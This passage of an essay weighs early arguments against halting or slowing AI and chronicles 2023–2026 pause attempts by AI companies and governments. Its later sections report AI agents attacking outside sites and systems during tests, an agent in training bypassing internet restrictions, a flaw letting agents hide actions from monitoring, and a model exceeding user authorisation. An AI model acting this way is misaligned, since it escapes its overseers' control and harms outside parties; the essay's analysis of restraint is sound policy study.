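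Concentration also makes regulation politically harder. Governments can enforce a rule on a few rich companies far more easily than on millions of programmers, but those companies have more to lose and better access to the governments. Bostrom anticipated something like this in 1998. He expected hardware to decide when AI arrived, but he thought development might well continue without any assurance of safety, because profit, curiosity and ideology could be strong enough to prevent people from agreeing on a ban and carrying it out. He saw no natural stopping point, since every step would be profitable. These doubts didn't depend on AI being built by small groups on ordinary machines, so the arrival of huge clusters does not answer them.

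### Grading the belief about hardware

Failing to predict scaling deserves little blame. A writer in 2006 or 2010 would have had to foresee that neural networks, then out of favour, would be the method that succeeded, that they would keep improving steadily as compute grew a millionfold or more, and that companies would pay billions of dollars for that compute. Moravec, who had thought about hardware for thirty years, did not foresee the spending. Bostrom recognised that money would matter but was wrong about the training method. Even after the success of 2012, the pattern took some years to become clear, and Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, still declined to assume that hardware trends determine progress in software. Of the four verdicts a grader can give, the best fit is a reasonable premise that later proved false.

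Writers who made no allowance for scaling did worse. They could have asked what a ban would look like if hardware were the limit without believing that it was. By 2010 Shulman and Sandberg had seen that a hardware-limited AI would appear on one of the largest computers in the world, but they applied the idea to the speed of an intelligence explosion and did not discuss whether inspectors could find the computer. The institute's 2010 paper mentions hardware and datasets in one sentence and treaties in another. It does not discuss whether the first affects the second, though one of its seven authors was lecturing on the subject that autumn.

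Yudkowsky's chapter is a more interesting case because he did allow for brute force. He suggested that researchers need some minimum level of understanding to build AI, and that this minimum falls as hardware improves. Natural selection was his extreme case, with enormous computation and no understanding. He considered this route dangerous, so it seems to follow that limits on the largest computers would buy time. He gave such limits two paragraphs, called their benefit dubious, predicted that the whole AI community would fight them "tooth and nail", and said that he would not spend much effort opposing them if they ever came close to passing. He thought that people should consider how far they could slow a technology down, but he did not estimate how many years these limits might buy. All this was in his draft of August 2006, so it was possible even then to notice that he had not followed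 through on the case for limits.

The dismissals that deserve the most criticism are those whose confidence could be justified only if AI did not scale with compute, and there are fewer of these than one might expect. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a treaty would be "difficult to enforce" because of AI's benefits and competition, so their claim doesn't depend on the mistaken premise that AI progress would come from software rather than large-scale computing. Dertouzos never relied on that premise either. More's "practically zero" is weakened in one respect, because limiting giant clusters does not require the agreement of six billion people, but his points about medical benefits and military uses remain.

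Yudkowsky's statement that the raw materials were already everywhere does deserve criticism. He had just conceded that nobody could calculate what a thousandfold increase in hardware would achieve, so he had no basis for saying that only knowledge was missing. A careful reader could have pointed this out in 2008. His stronger claim, that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy, relied partly on the same statement. Halting AI may still require coverage of the whole world, as he continues to believe, but a few governments could organise much of that coverage for as long as dangerous systems need large numbers of scarce chips. During that period, "difficult", his word for slowing a technology, describes the task better than "impossible".

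Joy shared the premise, but this last criticism doesn't apply to him because he still thought the verification problem could be solved. The clusters have made his inspectors' job easier than he had reason to expect, and he deserves no more credit for that than his critics deserve blame for not foreseeing it.

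## Which faults in the dismissals could be seen without knowing the outcome?

Some weaknesses in the dismissals of the 2000s could be seen without knowing that AI would come out of huge computing clusters, which the writers could hardly have foreseen. Someone reading More in 2000 or Yudkowsky in 2008 could have found these weaknesses by granting the writer's premises, then checking whether the conclusion followed and whether the wording was more confident than the reasons allowed.

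### What a leaky ban buys

Merkle told Ubiquity that a relinquishment is either 100 percent effective or not effective at all. His example was 99.99 percent, a figure that can be used in a calculation.

Suppose that AI would take 20 years if everyone working on it carried on, and that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the effort. Four times as many researchers would then go only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. If a ban removes 90 percent of the effort, the remaining tenth works at √0.1, or about 32 percent, of the old speed, and the 20 years become about 63. The ban delays AI by about 43 years even though one researcher in ten ignores it. At Merkle's 99.99 percent, the remaining researchers work at a hundredth of the old speed and need 2,000 years.

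The square root is only a guess. If a share s of the effort remains and speed is proportional to s^λ, the time needed is 20 / s^λ years. The table gives the results for three values of λ.

| How speed depends on effort | 90% comply | 99% comply | 99.99% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 200 years | 2,000 years | 200,000 years |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 63 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
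| Weakly (λ = 0.2) | 32 years | 50 years | 126 years |

Merkle's statement holds only if λ is zero, meaning that effort makes no difference to the speed of development. Anyone who believed that would also have to conclude, against More, that speeding up development in open societies was pointless.

The calculation overstates how much a ban would delay AI, because holdouts could buy computers that get faster for unrelated reasons. If half of all progress came from better hardware that the ban did not touch, a ban on research could at most double the time. A 90 percent cut in research would stretch 20 years to only about 30, and even Merkle's 99.99 percent would stretch it to just under 40. This objection was weaker for those who thought AI was mainly a software problem, because on their view faster computers would help the holdouts less.

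### The people who stay in

Merkle's better point is about who does the remaining work. In the passage the Foresight Institute circulated, he said that by backing away from technologies "we have simply ensured that the most responsible parties will not develop them". If he is right, a 43-year delay may not be worth it, because less careful people would then build the AI.

Whether a ban that only careful builders obey raises the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous the holdouts are and on what everyone else does with the extra time. Suppose careful builders would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the holdouts a 60 percent chance. Let q be the chance that the extra years remove the danger, either because someone works out how to build safe AI and the holdouts copy it, or because the police catch the holdouts. The ban leaves a risk of 0.6 × (1 − q), which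 is below 30 percent only if q is above one half. If the careful builders' risk were 50 percent, q would have to exceed only one sixth. In general, the ban reduces the risk when q is greater than 1 minus the ratio of the careful builders' risk to the holdouts' risk.

For nanotechnology, Merkle had some reason to think the gap between responsible and irresponsible parties was wide. The Foresight Institute had written guidelines, and he had designed a safer architecture himself. For AI, the best evidence comes from Yudkowsky, who also rejected relinquishment. In his chapter for *Global catastrophic risks*, he reported that in 2007 AI researchers still did not see Friendly AI as part of the problem. His search of the literature had turned up mostly short, non-technical papers whose only major reference in common was Isaac Asimov's fictional "Three Laws of Robotics". If that was so, the responsible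 parties were not yet doing much that the irresponsible ones would have left out. Merkle could fairly have said that they might become more careful as the danger came closer, but he would have needed to argue for it.

People also make this argument about countries. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online discussion, reproduces a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers recalls discussing the dangers of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. He writes that the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

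Grace described a game that helps to show when this reasoning works. Two players each own ten units of value. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so each does best to build. She then added a chance that any building destroys everything both players own. If that chance is 50 percent, a player who builds alone expects to lose one unit, while neither loses anything if both hold back. But a player whose rival builds expects to lose six units by building too and ten by abstaining, so each does best to copy the other. Building is always better when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and never better when it is above 90 percent.

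Grace said her numbers were made up, and in the game extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. The view at West Point is coherent for someone who thinks the risk is small. For someone who agrees with Joy or Yudkowsky about the danger, a rival's programme is a reason to negotiate, since both sides would rather abstain together than build together. Game theorists had studied games with this structure for decades before 2000, so people could have seen this without hindsight.

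### Banning and delaying

More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such benefits, and concluded that open societies should accelerate them. This conclusion does not follow, because even if a permanent worldwide ban is unachievable, people might still be able to slow the technology down for a generation. More never considered this possibility. The only partial restraints he discussed were a few countries or companies dropping out on their own and the voluntary avoidance of some especially dangerous techniques.

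But he evidently thought that slowing was possible. In the same Extropy Institute essay, he complained that Joy's fear-mongering "can only put a drag on progress", and that fear was already stirring up resistance to genetic research. His ethical case also depends on slowing being possible. He said that under relinquishment billions would go on dying of diseases that new technology could cure, but a ban could deprive them of those cures only if it slowed the technology.

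More could have made the two halves of his argument consistent by saying that a ban would stop honest medical research without stopping weapon-makers. He came close to saying this when he warned about disarming the responsible, and Joy had supplied a premise for it by writing that destructive nanotechnology is far easier to create than constructive nanotechnology. But More would then be claiming that relinquishment delays the wrong things, which is different from claiming that it can't work.

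More's ethical argument also holds up without his claim that relinquishment would be futile. Around 2000, more than 50 million people died each year, so more than two billion would die during a 43-year delay. If the technology would have prevented most of those deaths, the delay would do great harm. Someone who cared only about people alive at the time, and expected the technology to prevent all of those deaths, would support the delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than a third. Someone who cared about later generations, or doubted that a cure for ageing was coming, would accept a much smaller reduction. More and Joy disagreed about how to weigh these deaths against the risk of extinction, but neither worked through the comparison.

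Kurzweil made a smaller mistake of this kind. His objection that giving up a technology would be "economic suicide" applies to a country acting alone, but Joy had proposed that countries do it together, so none would fall behind. Kurzweil's points about underground work and cancer patients do apply to a joint ban, and his support for fine-grained relinquishment shows that he did not see the choice as all or nothing.

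Dertouzos wanted people to wait and to stop when danger was imminent. His advice is sound only if people can see the danger in time and stop quickly. Joy had already objected in his essay that people who leave the right decision until the end may no longer be able to make it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky avoided the gap that More fell into, because they kept the question of pace apart from the question of a ban.

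### One defector

Yudkowsky's argument about unanimity is valid. If a single AI can destroy humanity whatever friendly AIs do to protect it, and no AI can stop people from building more AIs, then one builder is enough to cause the disaster, and only a restraint that binds everyone can prevent it for good. He applied the same reasoning to a proposal to design AIs that never grow past a fixed level of ability. If these capped AIs can't stop anyone from building an uncapped one, he wrote, they "cancel out of the equation".

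But his image of dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up implies a rate of dealing, which he didn't discuss. In a shuffled pack, the ace turns up on average at about the 26th card. That gives the dealer about 26 years if he deals one card a year, and more than a century if he deals one every four years. He is doomed at either speed if nothing else changes, but dealing slowly gives him much more time to change something.

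Yudkowsky himself described things that a delay could change. He thought that success at enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier. He also described a "nightmare scenario" in which people are stuck with powerful, public AI techniques that cannot produce Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work from scratch. Three more decades would directly remedy this. He probably cared little about delay because he was thinking on a much longer timescale. He wrote that to last another million years, humanity must drive each risk nearly to zero, and on that scale 40 years is useful only if someone solves the problem in that time.

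The number of groups that can defect also matters. Suppose each group able to build a dangerous AI has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it should. With 10 groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 10 percent. With 100 groups it is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. A restriction that cut the number of capable groups from 100 to 10 would fail Yudkowsky's test for a unanimous strategy but would still remove most of the danger.

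Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a later paper. Armstrong's *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2012) showed that if the agents are identical, their best strategies are also ones that no single agent gains by abandoning. This isn't guaranteed for rivals with different aims. Both papers came too late for anyone in the 2000s to be faulted for missing them, but anyone could have done the arithmetic then.

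Yudkowsky also classed slowing a technology as a majoritarian strategy, a few lines after writing that such a strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. For AI, he thought one probably could. The two statements are consistent only if slowing is meant to delay a catastrophe rather than prevent it. A defector could still cause a disaster, but the years gained before then would not be lost. Yudkowsky didn't explain this, and readers who remember only the line about halting can easily miss it.

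He also overlooked the difference between agreement and compliance. More thought relinquishment needed six billion people to agree because he imagined it as voluntary, but laws routinely bind people who don't agree with them. Yudkowsky's definition of a unanimous strategy requires "unanimous cooperation", which blurs the two in the same way. A halt needs everybody who could build the AI to refrain, whether they want to or not. Enforcing that would still be very hard, especially if anyone with a computer could build it, as he believed.

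The plan he preferred would also have ended in an enforced halt. He wanted the first powerful AI to be friendly and to prevent any hostile AI from being created. In one of his illustrations of how an AI might secure its lead, it uses economic domination, covert action or blackmail to halt or slow other projects. So he didn't object to a worldwide halt, provided that an AI enforced it after one team had solved Friendly AI on the first try. A critic in 2008 could have asked why people who objected to Joy's inspectors should prefer this.

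Years later, under a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter told someone who had made the all-or-nothing argument that it would rule out all arms control treaties. The objection works against Merkle, whose standard applies to any technology. It works less well against Yudkowsky, because a state that hides some nerve gas can't destroy everyone, and he limited his argument to cases in which one violator can.

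### Decades in which to work

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a majoritarian strategy can sometimes work for people who have decades to pursue it. He dated his draft 31 August 2006 and publicly called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs in March 2023, nearly 17 years later. A reader might conclude from these dates that he had the time and wasted it.

That judgment depends on when AI would start to alarm people, which he couldn't know. He could have used the dates that others were giving. Joy expected an intelligent robot by 2030, and Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. Anyone who took these dates seriously in 2006 would have expected more than 20 years before such machines arrived, which roughly meets the condition in the remark.

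Some campaigns had also succeeded in less time. Chemists published their warning about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. The international campaign against landmines began in 1992, and states signed a treaty in 1997. Yudkowsky was right that history books leave out the failures, and neither of these campaigns asked states to give up anything as valuable as AI. Still, they suggest that "decades" was a cautious estimate for the movements that succeeded.

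He never checked whether his own condition held for slowing AI. He told readers not to attempt a majoritarian strategy unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and added that one life would not be enough. A researcher at a tiny institute could reasonably decide that he was the wrong person to lead such a movement, but he was writing in an academic volume on global risks, and some of its readers might have been suited to lead one.

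### "Impossible" and "practically zero"

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky criticised one word in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name. Its organisers wrote that a carefully chosen group "can" make a significant advance in a summer. He called this a genuine mistake, because so definite a guess carries "a specific burden of improbability", and said he would not have objected to "might".

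By that standard, "unworkable" and "impossible" need justifying too. Yudkowsky softened the second with "tends to require", but he gave no estimate for the politics, though he was more explicit on other subjects, writing that sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable case. More's "practically zero" has the same defect, and it matters more in his essay because he was weighing that chance against human extinction. One chance in a thousand of saving six billion people is worth six million lives on average, and one chance in a billion is worth six. "Practically zero" could describe either. More accused Joy of loading the dice as Pascal did in his wager on God, but with stakes this large, More's own conclusion depends on odds he didn't give.

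The missing numbers also made it hard to compare the plans. Raising $100 million is surely easier than changing global politics, as Yudkowsky wrote, but building a Friendly AI also required solving what he called a technical challenge of extreme difficulty before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. He should have compared the chance of raising the money and solving the problem in time with the chance of a political change large enough to help.

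Grace later wrote that one shouldn't apply such different standards of ambition to plans for building safe AI and plans for stopping dangerous AI. She made fun of the habit with an imaginary conversation, in which some people plan to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and give up after a decade and a half. When others ask whether they shouldn't try to stop the dangerous AI, they reply that coordinating so many people would be delusional. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute did this in a milder form in 2010, when they gave the difficulty of enforcing a treaty as a reason to work mainly on Friendly AI. The evidence supported their description of a treaty as "difficult to enforce", but they didn't try to show that Friendly AI was less difficult.

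### The same tests for Joy

Joy fails some of the tests that his critics fail, and occasionally by a wider margin.

His flat rejection of defensive shields resembles Merkle's reasoning because it overlooks that a partial shield is worth having if it stops most engineered germs or delays them for some years. He also objected that nobody could build the shields in time, but he did not ask whether relinquishment could be ready in time.

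Joy's premises also imply that relinquishment is harder than he acknowledged. If knowledge alone is enough to build a dangerous technology, as he believed, and ideas can be freely copied, then one hidden group can undo a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky made the same argument about the need for unanimity eight years later. Joy could have answered that a ban would at least buy time, but he didn't. Like More, he did not distinguish a permanent ban from a delay when he wrote about relinquishment.

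Unlike his critics, Joy offered probabilities, but they were borrowed and did not measure what he needed. The 30 percent from Leslie is a risk of human extinction from all causes. To support his proposal, Joy needed estimates of how much of that risk came from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and how much of that part relinquishment would remove. His dates were more useful because readers could check his claim that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030.

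### Grace's verdict in 2022

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* appeared in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She thought many people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without considering it much. She suspected that one reason was a habit of treating any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. People with this habit treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all, and a regulation that won't obstruct every dangerous project as worthless. She added that this diagnosis was very possibly unfair. Merkle's remark of 2000, which she didn't cite, suggests that at least one person had reasoned this way.

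People sometimes attribute stronger claims to her than she made. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, and thought the first guess should be "probably". She used "slowing" to cover a general drop in funding, a shift of effort to safer kinds of AI, and a halt to some lines of work until researchers were confident they were safe. Most of these need no world government, and some need only a few funders or laboratories.

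Her opponents had objections that a delay calculation doesn't address. Grace reported that Alexander, like Merkle, thought a campaign by people worried about AI would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies. She also quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety.

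She answered Alexander with another model, in which two builders divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each one's safety work also benefits the other. If one builder puts everything into speed, then under some plausible settings the other still does best to put everything into safety, even though it then can't finish first, because its work makes the probable winner's AI safer. She warned that the result is sensitive to the settings and would not hold if the winner ignored the other's research.

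Grace replied to Byrnes that many AI researchers shared the worry. In the surveys she relied on, the median researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity. That weakens his second point more than his first, since politicians may still like jobs and cures. But such benefits don't always prevail, as Grace's list of restrained technologies includes fracking and much medical research.

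### Wei Dai and the reply

In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk online since the 2000s, accused the early AI safety writers of clearly erring by ignoring, or not emphasising enough, the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, and is close to what Yudkowsky used to call Friendliness. Dai added that some of these writers had since changed their minds about pausing, but had not publicly acknowledged the mistake and so were partly responsible for others repeating it.

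Yudkowsky's chapter supports the milder half of the charge. He did mention that the problem might be too hard to solve. He wrote that one of his strategies would work so long as the problem "is not completely beyond contemporary knowledge and technique", and that another required only that humans could solve it at all. But he put these remarks in asides and did not say what people should do if the problem proved too hard. By his own classification, the remaining options would have been slowing AI development, which was difficult, and halting it, which was impossible. A reader in 2008 could have noticed that his plan had no fallback.

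One of Dai's critics rejected the charge because people can fully accept the need for a long pause and still expect never to get one. This commenter claimed to have thought since the early 1990s that usefully long pauses were infeasible, for basically the same reasons as now, and to have since become only less hopeful about solving the problems, with or without a pause. The commenter is right that these views are consistent, and the early writers may have said little about a pause because they thought recommending one was pointless.

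But the reply also repeats the faults of the dismissals from 2000. The commenter allowed that there might be a "speed bump" but dismissed it as too short to help, without saying how short it would be or how much time the problems need. The commenter also said, without giving a probability, that no combination of people could ever bring about a longer pause. The commenter claims to have held this view since the early 1990s, but a dated text would be better evidence than memory.

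### Yudkowsky's change of course

For years Yudkowsky acted on the ranking in his chapter. By October 2013 his institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He told Open Philanthropy's staff in *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI by itself and that he did not particularly expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The institute would find people who could map out the theoretical problems, and the money to pay them.

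In March 2023 he argued for the opposite in Time magazine, calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban. His 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* again argues for a treaty.

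Yudkowsky's reason, given in Time, was that work on safety had fallen too far behind. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, and that there was no plan for doing it in the time left. MIRI gave a similar reason when it made an international halt its priority in January 2024, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. So Yudkowsky mainly changed his mind about the local strategy. He didn't claim that the politics had become easy, and wrote in Time that so large a demand would succeed only if policymakers realised that business as usual would kill their own children.

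He also kept the premise that had led him to call halting impossible. The title of the 2025 book summarizes the unanimity argument that one builder anywhere is enough. In 2008 he concluded from this that people should put their effort elsewhere. He now concludes that the ban has to reach everywhere and that states must be ready to use force against those who refuse. His proposal now centers on the distinction between agreement and compliance, which was missing from the chapter.

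His reversal doesn't prove that the chapter was wrong when he wrote it. Suppose that in 2008 he thought a small team had a 10 percent chance of solving Friendly AI in time, and a worldwide halt had a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Friendly AI was then the better choice. If the team's chance had fallen to 0.1 percent by 2023, the halt was better, even though its own chance had not changed. But in that case "impossible" was the wrong word for a halt in 2008, and he discouraged people who might have tried for one. We can't tell from the word what probability he had in mind.

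## What attempts at AI restraint have been made since 2023, and what came of them?

Yudkowsky's Time article of March 2023 was partly a reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published a week earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted developers to use it to write shared safety rules. If the companies did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought they were asking for too little.

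No laboratory announced the six-month pause the letter requested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version outperformed GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July. Max More had thought that six billion people would have to agree to relinquishment, but the letter failed to win agreement from the perhaps half a dozen companies it needed.

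Anthropic was one of the companies that carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that a pause in 2023 would have had no good use. He said the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Dertouzos had argued much the same in 2000, when he advised people to wait for evidence. The argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it does not explain why the companies could not have written safety rules in those six months, as the signatories had asked.

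In October 2025 the same institute collected signatures for a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The proposed prohibition was closer to Joy's relinquishment than the 2023 letter was, because it had no end date and its conditions might never be met. It was still narrower than his proposal, since it covered only one kind of AI. The leading companies kept working towards superintelligence.

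### A promise withdrawn

Until 2026, the best-known promise to stop was Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the danger. A rewritten policy without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

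Of the events since 2023, this one most directly supports the claim that competition defeats restraint. Anthropic, which wanted a reputation for caution, had bound itself in advance, and less than two and a half years later it made an exception for the situation in which stopping would hurt it most. Its new condition also follows Merkle's reasoning about what happens when only the responsible parties hold back. But the withdrawn promise does not show that Anthropic will never stop, and within nine months it had delayed its next model.

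### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in the second half of 2026, each time after its systems had misbehaved. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first slowdown. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest in its safety rules.

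OpenAI explained in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had paused only the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks) that prepares its latest models for release, and only for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a broader pause in frontier training, with resources moving to safety. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its use for hacking.

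The second stop was broader and shorter. On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the resumption to 1 October, so the stop lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the work done during the pause, which included moving training into an offline environment and setting AI agents to look for ways out of it. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said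 it had fixed.

OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, when training had been running for three weeks, two independent safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One of these would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

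OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But withholding a release does not stop development. OpenAI later published figures on how well its models predict text, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further one in the company's next internal model.

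### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic first held back some work in the summer, after its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

Anthropic's second step was more unusual because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage of the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the purpose was to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights against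 theft. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic also used the delay to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. But smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for part of it, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes, so the delay is better classed as a slowdown than a halt.

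Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He proposed that legislation set a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Amodei did not give that reason, but it fits his argument that laws have to bind everyone, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden. UNN also reports that Anthropic had postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and had recently suspended public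 releases of new ones.

How long these measures last depends on Anthropic. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and said the delay could be extended if the company's progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

### Attempts to include rivals

Every stop described so far applied to a single company. In August, after OpenAI had announced its first slowdown, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down. He noted that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them, but neither plan was yet in force.

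In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for slower AI development, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. By then Altman was interested too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told his staff that a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories was possible but might be hard to agree on. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training would free computers for paying customers, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to want one.

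Amodei published his essay the next day. He set out three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman agreed with him and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety.

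So rivals matched only the step that does not slow them down. Amodei thought parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. If so, the companies face an obstacle to joint restraint that writers in the 2000s hardly discussed.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents shared standards as a starting point. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, OpenAI argued that such standards would keep companies that take more precautions from falling behind. It said it had lost ground to competitors because of its own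 pause, without knowing whether they applied comparable standards. It did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in the scaling laws. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and do not reflect the gains from training models to reason step by step. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published. Still, the proposal is an attempt at a common measure of what a company has built, which Joy's inspectors would have needed.

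### What governments agreed to

Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, and its reported terms don't limit what the companies may train. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed its steps as encouraging and similar to Anthropic's evaluators, and Altman cited it as a basis for discussing common limits.

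Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Neither government agreed to slow AI development. The United States does slow Chinese development by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, a policy it introduced in 2022. This restriction is compulsory, but its purpose is to preserve the American lead over a rival.

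Trump refused to go further. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His refusal matters more than another leader's would, because most of the AI computing power that researchers have counted is in his country. Several of the dismissers had expected companies to resist a cautious state, but two leading companies asked for rules and the head of state declined to slow them down.

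### The record, classified

Nobody in this record who stopped or slowed work did so because a law or treaty required it, so the table leaves out whether an act was voluntary. "Halt" means some defined work stopped altogether, even if briefly.

| Event | Who acted | Length | Rivals covered | Slowdown or halt | Claim from the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Signatories asked; no laboratory complied | Six months proposed | Yes | Halt, never begun | More: people will not agree |
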